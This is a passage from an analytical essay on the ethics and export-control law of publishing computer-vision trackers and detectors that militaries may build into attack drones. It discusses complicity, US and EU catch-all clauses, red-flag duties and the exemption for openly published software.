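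A better reply is that the hammer maker does have a duty of care and easily meets it. Hammers do little harm compared with their usefulness, murderers could use many other heavy objects, and no redesign would make a hammer useless for violence but still good for nails. The risk is therefore reasonable, so the manufacturer isn't reckless on Douglas's definition. If a cheap change did prevent most hammer attacks, people would soon expect manufacturers to adopt it. A tracker may fail the same test, since developers can sometimes leave out a feature or a class of object without much loss to civilian users. Uniacke draws a similar requirement from the doctrine of double effect, a principle about acts with both good and bad results. Someone who can get the good result without the bad one should do so, and a driver who must swerve towards a pedestrian should at least sound the horn.

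### A later wrongdoer's free choice

One objection is that a developer isn't responsible for a death involving their published tracker because later choices by other people led to it. Usually several people could have refused, such as the engineer who adapted the software, the officer who ordered the drones and the soldier who launched one.

Philosophers use the term "complicity" for contributing to a wrong that someone else freely commits. In *On Complicity and Compromise*, Lepora and Goodin (2013) argue that a person is complicit if their contribution was neither involuntary nor accidental, and if they knew that they were contributing and that the other person's act was wrong. "Culpable ignorance" of either fact is also enough. The person does not have to share the wrongdoer's purpose.

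A developer who publishes a tracker clearly meets the first condition. Whether the developer knows enough is less clear. The developer knows that somebody will probably misuse the tracker, but not who will do it or what they will do, and Lepora and Goodin's conditions concern a contribution to a particular wrong. General knowledge may sometimes be enough. Someone who sold rifles at a roadside without asking questions, in a town where half the buyers were gang members, couldn't escape blame by saying that they didn't know which buyers those were. Where the proportion is 1 in 20,000, the claim of complicity looks weak.

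Complicity also comes in degrees. Lepora and Goodin's own précis of the book (2017) grades a contribution by how close it was to the wrong, how reversible and how frequent. According to *Lepora and Goodin on Complicity*, a summary of the book, the person who fires the rifle in an assassination is closer to the harm than the person who procured it. A tracker's developer is further away still. The summary lists four things that determine blame: how bad the wrong was, how responsible the contributor was, how much they contributed and how far they shared the purpose. An ordinary tracker developer scores low on the last two, whereas a company like ZIR, which sells a module for strike drones, makes a large contribution and fully shares the purpose. (Whether ZIR does anything wrong is another matter.)

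Assigning the developer a little blame doesn't reduce the attackers' blame, because responsibility isn't a fixed quantity to be divided. Lepora and Goodin hold that even people who commit a wrong jointly each bear full responsibility for it. So a later wrongdoer's free choice explains why the developer's blame is small, but doesn't eliminate it. That choice has even less effect on the duty to take care, just as pool owners put up fences even though trespassers choose to climb in.

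### If someone else would have published it

Replaceability looks like a strong defence for detectors such as YOLOv5, which have many substitutes. Expected-value calculations can help test it. Thomas Douglas, in *An Expected-Value Approach to the Dual-Use Problem* (2013), imagines a scientist deciding whether to find out how a flu virus could spread through the air. The work has a 50% chance of leading to a vaccine that saves 5,000 lives and a 5% chance of leading to an attack that kills 100,000 people. On average it saves 2,500 lives and causes 5,000 deaths, so the scientist should not do it.

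He first assumes that nobody else would make the discovery. But suppose that a rival team has a 90% chance of publishing the same result with the same effects. The expected loss is then 2,250 lives if the scientist abstains and 2,500 if she goes ahead, so her decision adds 250 expected deaths instead of 2,500. That reduction may excuse her from making great personal sacrifices. But the rival team also reduces the expected benefit of her work by 90%, so if the expected harm outweighed the expected benefit before, it still does.

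Replaceability changes the answer only when substitutes are easier for military users to get than for civilians, or the reverse. If armies have good substitutes for a component and civilians don't, publishing it does more good than harm, even though some users build weapons. That may be true of some trackers. Russian defence companies can get Platform-GNS for free, while a volunteer rescue team can't train its own detector so easily. It is less likely to be true when the weapon builders are a militia or a small drone workshop, which may depend on published models as much as the rescuers do.

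Lepora and Goodin define complicity as a "causal (or potentially causal)" contribution, so a contribution can count even if someone else could have made it. Otherwise, a getaway driver could deny complicity because the gang had a second driver waiting.

### When the military use is justified

A developer can be complicit only if there is a wrong to be complicit in. If a Ukrainian drone uses a published detector to stop a column of invading tanks, many people would see no such wrong. Trusilo and Danks don't really address this possibility, since the outcome they treat as foreseeable is use in conflict by any side, for any reason.

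Forge accepts that people may harm an attacker to prevent greater harm, but he thinks self-defence is a much weaker justification for making weapons in advance. The makers would need to show that the weapons are necessary, that nobody will acquire them for evil purposes and that there is no alternative. He thinks this is close to impossible, and concludes that scientists should do weapons research only in exceptional circumstances, which in his view never arise.

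Ukraine is a hard case for that conclusion. A country under invasion has good reason to think that weapons are necessary and that the alternatives have failed, and Forge's own theory permits harm that prevents worse harm. But his worry about who else will acquire the weapons is decisive against an open release. A developer who publishes a model's weights supplies Russia as well as Ukraine, whereas a company that supplies a guidance module to Ukraine's army has at least chosen its customer. One side's right to defend itself can't justify supplying both, so a developer who relies on self-defence has to show that the defenders gain more from the release than the attackers do. Hardly any developer could know that, and one who never thought about it was only lucky if the tracker happened to help the defenders.

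### Components made for targeting

Responsibility does seem to grow as a component gets closer to targeting, perhaps because there is less good to weigh against the weapons. In an invented example, 50 people build each of three components into weapons. The general tracker has a million downloads, so 1 user in 20,000 builds weapons and 999,950 uses are harmless. A detector for people seen from the air has 10,000 downloads, mostly from rescue and wildlife groups, so the share is 1 in 200 and 9,950 uses are harmless. A detector trained on one army's vehicles has 200 downloads, so the share is 1 in 4 and 150 uses are harmless.

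A more specific component also leaves the integrator with less work, so its developer contributes more. The developer knows more about the likely use, and the choice of training images may reveal a purpose. Knowledge, contribution and shared purpose all matter for complicity, so these factors tend to increase together as a component becomes more specific. Impact Ethics' *When Intent Isn't Enough* (2026) calls for proportionate responses, with stronger oversight for greater risks, and specificity is a reasonable rough guide to risk.

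A model's specificity is only a rough guide to its developer's responsibility. Researchers who document war crimes may also want a detector for one army's tanks, and a detector built for one narrow civilian job may be less useful to an army than a general one. More seriously, general models are removing the need for specific ones. SAM 3 finds whatever the user names, so Meta never had to decide whether to include a class for tanks. A rule based only on specificity would place the least responsibility on the developers whose models save a weapon builder the most work. A better test would be how much an integrator still has to add.

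Ethicists disagree about how strict the resulting duty should be. Miller and Selgelid (2008), in *Ethical and philosophical consideration of the dual-use dilemma in the biological sciences*, say that scientists should sometimes avoid research when the potential for harmful misuse is great. Forge goes much further, holding that only the prevention of harm can justify research that risks harm, and that researchers should share risky results only within networks of trusted colleagues. By that standard, a tracker's use in mountain rescue would help justify developing it, but its use in sports broadcasts or shops would not.

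This is probably too strict. Driving to the beach puts pedestrians at some risk and prevents no harm, yet hardly anyone thinks it wrong if the driver is careful. Forge could answer that pedestrians mostly drive too, whereas the people killed in Zaporizhzhia got little from better football coverage. That is a good reason to give the risk extra weight when the people who bear it don't share the benefits, but not to ignore the benefits altogether.

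### How researchers describe the dilemma

Young researchers often face this question when choosing a career. In *Abstracted Away*, Raman, Gallegos and Srivathsa (2026) recall the first month of their graduate degrees, when news reports described armies using computer vision and they read Kalluri and colleagues' study of surveillance patents. All three were working to improve AI, in different areas, and began to worry that this work "would require complicity". Fellow students were curious but kept an emotional distance. Senior researchers encouraged them to build "ethical" versions of the technology, and some warned that a reputation as the "ethics person" could mean they got less credit for their technical skills.

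Raman and colleagues took the advice to mean that the technology was coming whatever anyone did, which is the argument from replaceability again. The advice is also a poor fit for weapons. A person detector that works equally well on people of every skin colour is fairer to pedestrians, and it would also make a drone better at detecting people. Raman and colleagues base their account on three people's memories and 16 hours of recorded discussion, so it can't show how common such doubts are. But it suggests that some researchers clearly foresee military use and don't know what they should do about it.

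One student's refusal would change very little and might end that student's career. Forge observes that the "single-author technology" no longer exists, and Miller (2018), in *Dual Use Science and Technology, Ethics and Weapons of Mass Destruction*, treats the problem as one of collective responsibility. That suits trackers, because the people who know the parts are not the people who know the use. Universities, conferences and hosting sites can take precautions that would be ruinous for a student acting alone, so much of the duty should fall on them. In the survey by Kaffee and colleagues, only 37.5% of respondents felt positive about the support their institutions gave them to prevent misuse, and 14% had no support available.

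## How do end-use controls and catch-all clauses assign responsibility?

A firm that exports an ordinary product can break the law because of what its customer plans to do with it. Governments wrote these rules with machine tools and chemicals in mind, but the rules also cover software. They define what a supplier has to know much more exactly than the philosophers do, and they require less of the supplier. A developer who expects that some army will use a tracker usually has no duty under these rules until the evidence points to a particular customer.

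### From lists to catch-all clauses

Most export control works from a list. Officials decide which products matter for weapons, describe them by technical thresholds and require a licence to export anything that meets the description. In the United States, the State Department licenses weapons, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses dual-use products on the Commerce Control List (Cremean, *AI Export Controls*, 2025). Officials are therefore responsible for judging what is dangerous. Exporters must classify their own products correctly, and even an honest mistake is a violation, but the list gives them no reason to ask how the buyer will use the product.

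Control lists mostly leave out general components. Brockmann of SIPRI explains that software needs a licence if a list describes it directly, or if somebody "specially designed or modified" it to develop, produce or use another controlled item. A tracker written for sports broadcasts meets neither test, even if the drone that ends up carrying it does. Cremean finds that American controls on AI concentrate on hardware, and that the few on software cover niche products. In January 2020, for example, BIS began to control software that trains a neural network to find objects in satellite and aerial images. The entry applied only to programs with a graphical interface for picking out the objects, along with several other features, so it did not cover a detector library on its own. A broader attempt, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, covered the weights of the most powerful closed models.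 BIS never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026 in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*.

Buyers can get around a control list by ordering products that fall just outside it. In the 1980s Iraq equipped its missile and chemical weapons programmes largely from Western suppliers, and much of what it bought was not on any list. In December 1990, four months after Iraq invaded Kuwait, President George H. W. Bush announced the Enhanced Proliferation Control Initiative, or EPCI. It would require exporters to get a licence for any product they knew would be used in chemical or biological weapons or missiles. Such a rule is called a catch-all clause, and BIS still uses "EPCI" and "catch-all" interchangeably, for instance in its *Deemed Exports FAQs*.

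The European Union put a catch-all clause for weapons of mass destruction into its first dual-use regulation in 1994, and in 2000 it added one for military use in countries under an arms embargo. The four export control regimes followed between 2002 and 2004. These are informal groups of supplier states that agree on common lists for nuclear, chemical and biological, missile and conventional military technology. Their agreements aren't binding law, so each government writes its own catch-all clause, and the clauses differ a good deal.

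### The American rules

Part 744 of the Export Administration Regulations contains the American catch-all clauses. They apply to products in the United States, to American products anywhere in the world, and to some foreign products made with American technology.

| Rule | Products | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons (744.2, 744.4) | Any | Worldwide, with exceptions for some allies on nuclear items |
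| Missiles and drones (744.3) | Any | Countries of missile concern, or worldwide if the missile or drone would deliver a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon |
| Military use or user (744.21) | Any | Russia and Belarus |
| Military use or user (744.21) | Only those on a special list | China, Burma, Cambodia, Nicaragua and Venezuela |
| Military intelligence (744.22) | Any | The countries above except Nicaragua, plus embargoed countries |
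| Support by US persons (744.6) | Services, and products outside the regulations | Weapons of mass destruction, missiles and military intelligence |

The drone rule requires a licence for any product that the exporter knows will be used to design, make, operate or repair a drone with a range of at least 300 km in a country of missile concern, a group that has long included China and Russia. The V2U would need five hours to fly that far, so small attack drones probably fall short of the threshold. But under the current text, in eCFR's *Restrictions on certain rocket systems*, an exporter also needs a licence if it knows that its product will go into a drone in one of these countries and cannot find out the drone's range. This clause is more likely than the rule on military customers to apply to an American firm that sells a person tracker to a Chinese drone maker.

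That rule, set out in BIS's *Restrictions on certain 'military end uses' or 'military end users'*, defines both terms broadly. Military end use includes building a product into a weapon and anything that "supports or contributes to" a weapon's operation, maintenance or development. Military end users include the armed forces, the national police and any organisation whose work supports military end uses. Any product for Russia or Belarus needs a licence, and BIS's policy is to refuse it, with a partial exception for food and medicine.

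For China and the other four countries, the same broad definitions apply only to products on a separate list, Supplement No. 2. It includes bearings that work above 300 °C, hydraulic fluids, some cameras, and software for avionics and certain drones. In the version updated in August 2026 and reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 744*, no entry names vision or tracking software. Ordinary software for detecting people therefore needs a licence if it is knowingly sold to a Russian police force, but generally doesn't under this rule if it is sold to a Chinese infantry unit. Other rules might still apply, because many Chinese military institutions are on the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign buyers, and the military intelligence rule covers any product.

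Changes in 2026 made these clauses more important. In January BIS (2026) dropped the licence requirement for commercial drones that can fly for less than an hour when they are exported to most members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the regime for conventional arms and related dual-use goods. In August it extended the easing to many more drones and most destinations, according to Arnold & Porter's *BIS Issues Final Rule Easing Drone Export Controls Alongside President's New Tariffs* (2026), but kept tighter rules for drones with certain lasers, thermal cameras or navigation systems. It also added drones and their software to Supplement No. 2. According to DLA Piper (2026), the newly eased drones now need a licence only for embargoed countries or for prohibited uses and users. Much of the screening that licensing officers used to do for these drones now depends on what the exporter knows about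 its customer.

The rule on US persons applies to people instead of products. An American engineer may not, without a licence, perform "any contract, service, or employment" that the engineer knows may help one of the prohibited uses, even if every tool involved is foreign. The military part of the rule covers only military intelligence, according to eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"*. In *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024), BIS proposed extending it to ordinary armed forces and arms production, but the text in force in August 2026 did not include this. Engineers who help a foreign army build a weapon still have to consider the State Department's separate rules on arms.

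### Armies that the rules leave alone

The American rule on military customers covers seven countries, and Poland isn't one of them, so the rule wouldn't apply if Poland's army bought the same person detector, whether for a weapon or for any other purpose. The rule depends on the customer's nationality and role, not on how the customer is likely to use the product. The only significant exception for friendly armies is the drone rule, because the group of countries of missile concern has also long included partners such as Israel and Saudi Arabia.

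Governments draw the line there because they generally regard their allies' armies as legitimate customers, and licensing every office program that a friendly defence ministry buys would take a great deal of work for very little security. Weapons and the parts specially designed for them need a licence for most allied destinations anyway. A guidance module like ZIR's, if sold from the United States, would almost certainly be on a control list. The gap is in general components, which no list covers and which allied armies can buy without a licence.

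Because of the same gap, these rules don't address whether an army obeys the laws of war. Brockmann notes that after years of discussion, states have not agreed which military uses of AI are dangerous enough to deserve stricter export control, and he mentions Lavender, the Israeli system for selecting targets. He would like states to extend military end-use controls to more high-risk users. The catch-all clauses give no guidance to a developer whose main worry is unlawful killing by an allied army.

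### What counts as knowledge

Each catch-all clause depends on what the exporter knew at the time of the sale. The regulations define "knowledge" to include both certainty and "an awareness of a high probability" that something is true or will happen. Officials can infer that awareness if the exporter consciously disregarded or deliberately avoided facts. This definition has been in the rules since 1996, according to a compliance blog run by NYU's law school.

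In Heather Douglas's terms, the definition covers many reckless exporters and those who deliberately avoid learning the facts, but it excludes most negligent ones. An exporter who never thinks about weapons, and whose customer gives no sign of wanting one, has not broken the rule. In 2004 BIS proposed adding a "reasonable person" standard, which would have moved the test towards negligence, but the older wording is still in force.

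Nobody has put a figure on "high probability", but in the example of the invented tracker with a million downloads, the 1 in 20,000 chance that a given user builds weapons is nowhere near it. The 1 in 6 chance for a user who uploads hours of footage from a war zone is probably not near it either. The definition still has some force. In 2025 BIS reached a settlement that depended on what an exporter had "reason to know", not on actual knowledge alone. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes this as an escalation that BIS had signalled in guidance since July 2024.

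### Red flags and warnings from the government

An exporter who knows of suspicious facts, but not enough to trigger the controls, has a duty to ask questions. BIS calls these facts "red flags", meaning abnormal circumstances that suggest an export may be heading for a prohibited use, user or country. BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* lists 29 examples. Some are traditional, such as a customer who pays cash for a very expensive item or a small bakery that orders sophisticated lasers. Many of the newer ones concern advanced chips. BIS added the last, on customers with blacklisted owners, in September 2025 and suspended it six weeks later until 9 November 2026.

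If there are no red flags, the exporter may normally rely on what the customer says. If there are, it has to investigate. If the answers don't explain the flags, it should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS and wait. An exporter that goes ahead anyway risks a finding that it had "knowledge" all along.

BIS also tells exporters not to "self-blind." A company may not instruct its sales staff to keep customers from mentioning what they want a product for, and BIS will usually treat such an instruction as a reason for a heavier penalty. One employee's knowledge can count as the company's. But the advice concerns information that reaches a firm in the normal course of business, and it doesn't oblige anyone to go looking for more. A company with sales staff and order forms therefore has duties that a developer without customers doesn't have.

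The government can also tell an exporter directly that it needs a licence. Under the military rule, a senior BIS official can do this for "any item" if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach a military user in one of the seven countries. An oral notice takes effect at once, and a written one must follow within two working days. Once notified, the exporter needs a licence regardless of what it knew about the end use. This also closes the gap for China, because BIS can require a licence for a product that isn't in Supplement No. 2. In August 2022 Nvidia disclosed that it had received such a notice for its most advanced chips, covering China and Russia. An exporter that hasn't received a notice can't assume that it doesn't need a licence.

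Officials also send companies and universities "red flag" letters, a milder warning that one of their customers may have illegally passed on the same type of product before, as JD Supra's *BIS issues guidance on addressing diversion risk* explains. The recipient must then look into the customer more carefully. Officials often know far more about a buyer than the seller can find out, and a letter gives the seller some of that knowledge and the duty that goes with it.

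### The European version

Regulation 2021/821 governs exports of dual-use items from the European Union. Its catch-all clause, Article 4, covers unlisted items intended for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles that carry them, for military end use in a country under an arms embargo, or for use as parts in military items previously exported from the EU without permission.

The exporter needs a licence once its national authority has told it that the item is or may be intended for one of these uses. If the exporter becomes aware of such a use itself, it must notify the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence. An American exporter with the same knowledge needs a licence without waiting for such a decision. Member states may also require a licence when an exporter has "grounds for suspecting" a prohibited use, so a suspicious order can have different consequences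 in neighbouring countries.

The European trigger is wider than the American one in some respects and narrower in others. It covers every country under an arms embargo, including Sudan, which has been under an EU embargo since 1994 and isn't one of the seven countries in the American rule. But the EU defines military end use mainly as building an item into listed military equipment, or using it to develop, produce or maintain such equipment, and has no separate rule for military users. If an embargoed army ran a person tracker on an office computer to review video from civilian drones, the American definition would cover it, but the European one might not.

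Article 5, added in 2021, covers unlisted cyber-surveillance items that may be used for internal repression or serious violations of human rights or the laws of war, wherever the customer is. Unlike the military rules, it therefore addresses the user's conduct. But the regulation defines these items as ones specially designed for covert surveillance of people by monitoring or analysing data from information and telecommunication systems. Under the European Commission's October 2024 guidelines, facial recognition for stored video could qualify, but only after a careful check of whether its makers designed it for covert surveillance, so a general tracker would almost never qualify.

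Article 9 lets a member state control further items for reasons of public security or human rights. The Netherlands used it in 2023 to control machines that make advanced chips. Under Article 10, other member states can require a licence for an item on such a national list by informing the exporter that the item may serve a use of concern. In principle, a single government could use Article 9 to control person detectors, though this would put its own developers at a disadvantage. The Commission's 2025 revision changed the EU's common list, mainly for quantum and chip technology, but not these four articles.

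### A doubtful order for a person tracker

Suppose a firm in Oregon sells a program that counts and tracks people in shopping centres. The program isn't on any control list. A distributor in Kazakhstan that opened five months ago orders 600 copies, saying they are for shopping centres in Almaty. The distributor wants the version that runs offline on a small on-board computer, declines the free installation and training, and doesn't answer when the sales manager asks whether it will resell the program abroad.

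The firm's item is unlisted and Kazakhstan isn't one of the seven countries, so the sale would not normally need a licence. But Kazakhstan borders Russia, and any product needs a licence if the seller knows that the Russian military will get it. Whether this sale needs one therefore depends on what the firm knows.

The order raises several flags on BIS's list. The distributor has little business history, has turned down routine installation and training, and is evasive about re-export. The product also fits the stated purpose badly, because shopping centres have fixed cameras with mains power and rarely need software for an on-board computer. The firm doesn't know who the final user is, since the buyer is only a distributor. None of this proves anything, because legitimate companies can be new and some customers install software themselves. But together, the flags mean the firm must ask which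 shopping centres have ordered the program, how many cameras they have and who will install it.

What happens next depends on the answers:

- If the distributor produces contracts with a company that makes cleaning robots for shopping centres, and the company confirms them, the on-board version makes sense and the firm can go ahead.
- If the distributor names a buyer that turns out to supply a Russian drone workshop, the firm has knowledge. It needs a licence, which BIS would refuse.
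- If the distributor says only that its customers are confidential, the flags remain. The firm should turn down the order or submit the facts to BIS and wait.

If the firm gets the last answer, it should refuse the order, because 600 sales are worth less than the risk and it would have trouble later explaining why it went ahead. It should also keep a record of its questions. The distributor could probably get a similar program elsewhere, but that isn't part of the legal test.

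If the firm makes a proper inquiry before selling and the distributor lies convincingly, the firm hasn't broken the military rule. The distributor breaks it if it sends the program on to the Russian military, because American rules still apply to an American product each time it is resold. Responsibility therefore falls on those in the chain who know about the military use, and several people can be responsible for the same transfer.

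The result could be different with another final user or a firm based in the EU. If the suspected final user were the Chinese army, the firm could probably sell without a licence, unless the program was going into a drone, the buyer was on the Entity List or military intelligence was involved. If it were the Polish army, there would be no prohibited use to investigate. An EU firm with the same unresolved doubts about Russia might not have to notify anyone under Article 4, because that duty depends on awareness, though its own country may have adopted the stricter rule on suspicion. Separate sanctions on Russia would still apply.

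The firm learned enough to be suspicious because the distributor had to place an order. If the firm had put the program on a public website, it would have had no order to examine, and these controls generally exempt software that anyone can get freely.

Hosting a tracker doesn't bring its developer firmly within the rules either, because BIS has long held that foreigners who use software on an American server are not receiving an export, provided they can't download it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The rule that Wiley describes narrows this exception for computing power. Since November 2026, exporters of advanced AI chips need a licence if they know that a foreign data centre will supply large amounts of computing to companies based in China or certain other countries. Data centres and chip exporters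 must investigate who owns their customers. The threshold is far above the amount of computing needed to run a person detector, but the rule shows that BIS is willing to require suppliers of a remote service to know their customers.

### Penalties and deterrence

Between January 2025 and November 2026, BIS imposed six corporate penalties over exports to Russia, totaling $5.6 million. Two of the six cases also involved China. These figures come from a count by the law firm Gibson Dunn, reported in YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian Geran-4 drone* (2026). In the same period, BIS fined Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, $252 million over exports to China, 45 times the total for the six Russia cases.

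BIS has not become more lenient overall. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs it, told a U.S. House committee in July 2026 that its penalties had risen more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025. But enforcement now focuses more on China. The Justice Department closed its special unit for Russia sanctions and export cases in February 2025, and BIS added nobody to the Entity List for more than a year before November 2026, when it listed seven companies it accuses of diverting advanced chips.

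The case closest to a general component is BIS's $95 million fine against Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software. In July 2025 the Justice Department announced that Cadence had agreed to plead guilty over sales to a front for China's National University of Defense Technology, a military institution on the Entity List. Employees of Cadence's Chinese subsidiary knew who the real customer was, and the law attributed their knowledge to the company. So a software supplier can face a large penalty under the knowledge standard, at least when a blacklisted buyer and internal messages make the knowledge easy to prove.

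The controls do not appear to have cut off supply. Ukraine's military intelligence agency examined a jet-powered Geran-4 that came down near Kyiv on 12 August 2026 and found date codes on 12 parts, seven of them from 2026. Timing chips with markings consistent with the American company CTS had date codes as late as March, so they reached a Russian factory and were used in a weapon within about five months. The drone held at least 98 foreign components, 76 of them from American companies.

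The penalties may still deter manufacturers. Vishay, whose diode was in the drone, said it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022, and that may well be true. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said parts usually arrive through "a chain of three or four intermediaries" in other countries. By the time a part crosses the last border, the manufacturer may know nothing about it, and the person who does know may be beyond the reach of American courts. There is also no way to tell how many parts Russia would have obtained without the rules, or how much more it now pays for them. The rules may make a large company careful about its direct customers, but fines of under $1 million have not stopped a distributor network that sells cheap parts in bulk.

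Software would be even harder to police. Investigators knew that the Geran-4's chips were new because the makers had stamped dates on them, but a copied model file has no such stamp. Brockmann writes that authorities have to rely on special procedures, such as digital forensic audits of a company's computers, to detect illegal transfers of software. These audits can work on a company like Cadence, which keeps records of its customers, but they would find little at a distributor that deletes its files and even less at a developer who never kept any.

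## Do those controls reach a component that is published openly?

Usually they don't. If the Oregon firm posted its people-tracking program on a public website for anyone to copy, American export rules would stop applying to the program, even if a Russian drone workshop downloaded it. The catch-all clauses for such customers cover only products "subject to" the Export Administration Regulations, and published software isn't.

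### What counts as published

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, software is "published" once the public can get it "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website or handing it out freely at an open conference is enough. Before publication, researchers can also send an algorithm or a dataset to a journal's reviewers abroad without a licence, provided they intend it to become public if the journal accepts it.

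A companion rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security excludes from the controls software that results from fundamental research and that the researchers intend to publish. Fundamental research is work whose results scientists ordinarily share and for which they have accepted no secrecy conditions. A university group can therefore develop a tracker with foreign students and colleagues. The rule does not cover controlled software that someone else supplies to the project.

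According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, these exclusions exist because trying to control information that anyone can get is futile and would restrict research and public debate. Most other supplier states have similar exemptions for information "in the public domain" and for "basic scientific research". An unpublished paper isn't in the public domain, so a government can argue that publishing it needs a licence, as the Dutch government did over an influenza paper in 2012.

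The American exclusion has two exceptions. Some published encryption software stays under the regulations unless its source code meets extra conditions, which can include notifying the government. Since 2020 the regulations have also covered files posted online that are ready to load into a 3D printer or machine tool to make a gun. So BIS can keep control of a published file when it thinks the danger justifies it, and could in principle write a third exception for targeting models.

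The phrase about "further dissemination" can put careful developers at a disadvantage. Suppose a developer wants to keep a tracker away from armies, and asks each downloader for a name, a purpose and a promise not to pass the file on. That promise restricts further dissemination, so the tracker probably no longer counts as published, and the catch-all clauses would apply to it again. The completed forms could also show that the developer knew about a military customer. The extra burden is small, since the developer can refuse suspicious requests, but a developer who posts the file for everyone without asking questions has no such duties.

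### When a model counts as made for a weapon

The exclusions matter most for components that a control list would otherwise cover. In an analysis for SIPRI, Brockmann treats algorithms, training data and models as either "software" or "technology", which have different tests. For software, the test is again whether somebody "specially designed or modified" it for a controlled item. Technology means the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a product, and it is controlled only if it is "required" for the performance that put the product on the list.

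The Wassenaar Arrangement limits "required" to information that is "peculiarly responsible" for the controlled performance. If a list covers radars above a certain resolution, the antenna design that gives the radar its resolution is "required", but a guide to soldering circuit boards is not, even though it is needed to build the radar.

Brockmann suggests looking for evidence at each stage of a model's development, from setting its goals and preparing the data to choosing the algorithms and training the weights. A basic learning algorithm will rarely count as "required", even if the finished model is controlled. Arms makers often collect and label their own data or pay someone to do it, which makes the later stages easier to classify. But some states interpret "specially designed" more strictly than others, and Brockmann acknowledges that the method doesn't replace an ordinary assessment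 of each export.

Applied to three components like those in this field, the tests give different answers:

| Component | Made for a controlled item? | Private sale from the United States | Open publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| General detector such as YOLO11n | No | Licence only for a prohibited end use or user | Outside the regulations |
| Rescue dataset of people seen from the air | Almost certainly not | Licence only for a prohibited end use or user | Outside the regulations |
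| Detector fine-tuned for a maker of attack drones | Yes | Licence for almost every country | Probably needs State Department approval |

The dataset is the hardest component to classify because the photographs in HERIDAL were chosen and labelled for one task, finding people in mountains. That task is rescue, however, and the lists control drones for characteristics such as range, not for how well they find a person on a hillside. If a company added labels for rifles, uniforms and vehicles to the same photographs to fill an order from a maker of loitering munitions, a licensing officer would have a good case that the new labels are technology required for a weapon.

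Publishing the fine-tuned detector openly probably doesn't exempt it from the controls. The State Department's arms rules have their own exclusion for the "public domain", but Just Security notes that it depends on release through particular channels, such as bookshops, libraries and university research. Posting a file online isn't one of them, and the department has long held that people need its approval before releasing arms data to the public.

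These controls apply only to the fine-tuned version. The weapon maker can download the public detector and fine-tune it without help, so no controlled file crosses a border. Export control therefore covers a developer who sells the adapted model, but not one whose customers can adapt it themselves. Brockmann accepts that products intended for many uses may end up in sensitive military systems, but thinks that controlling all of them would seriously disrupt AI development and trade.

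### The rise and fall of category 4E091

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to control trained models directly, whatever their use. Its category 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that exporters would have needed a licence for every country. BIS expected to approve exports to 18 close partners and to refuse most others. An exception would have covered companies from the United States and those partners if the companies stored the weights securely.

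The rule exempted any weights that met the existing definition of "published". It also exempted closed models weaker than the best open-weight model, since there is little point in restricting a model when people can download a better one. In principle, a strong enough open-weight release by a Chinese laboratory could have loosened this American control.

BIS exempted open weights because it judged that their benefits outweighed the risks for the time being. One reason was that the best open models were less capable than the best closed ones. NTIA, a Commerce Department agency that advises on telecommunications, had recommended monitoring open models and keeping the option to restrict future ones. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* adds the practical reason that nobody can contain weights once they are public. *The Open-Weight Paradox*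 criticises the exemption for leaving most open-source AI development outside a system meant to slow China. That is an inconsistency, but BIS could not have removed it without narrowing its definition of "published".

Ordinary trackers were far below the threshold. Training a small detector like YOLO11n takes roughly 10¹⁸ operations, about 100 million times fewer than the threshold. This estimate assumes 500 passes through COCO's 118,000 training pictures at about 20 billion operations per picture.

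In May 2025, days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the category remained in the regulations until 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

No list entry has replaced it, but the government has controlled individual models by letter. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department told Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, that it needed a licence before giving any foreigner its Mythos and Fable models. The letter covered even Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Khawam writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that Anthropic switched the models off for everyone because it could not check each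 user's nationality in real time. DW reported that the department lifted the requirement at the end of June after Anthropic made several security commitments.

The letter treated remote access to a model as an export, which is hard to reconcile with BIS's long-standing view that using software on an American server is not an export. So in 2026 the government restricted a hosted service but left published models outside the controls, although only the supplier of a hosted service can see what its users do.

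A voluntary government review of new frontier models also leaves out open weights. Officials told companies in August that they were considering including them, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026). MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the review should cover them, and that a ban on dangerous models could be enforced against the sites that host the weights and the cloud companies that run them. Such enforcement is plausible for a huge language model, which few people can run without renting servers. It wouldn't work for YOLO11n, whose weights take up a few megabytes. A drone builder could get them by email and run them on a cheap computer, while rescue teams that follow the law would lose their usual source.

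### The free-speech obstacle

If the US government required a licence to publish trackers, it would also have to defend the rule in court. Requiring permission to publish is a "prior restraint", which the courts rarely allow under the First Amendment. The closest precedents date from the 1990s, when export rules treated strong encryption as a weapon.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish its source code, the text that programmers write and read. The State Department told him he needed a licence, and he sued. In *Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999), a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states ruled for him, two to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It also objected that officials could delay publication indefinitely,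 without clear criteria and with almost no judicial review.

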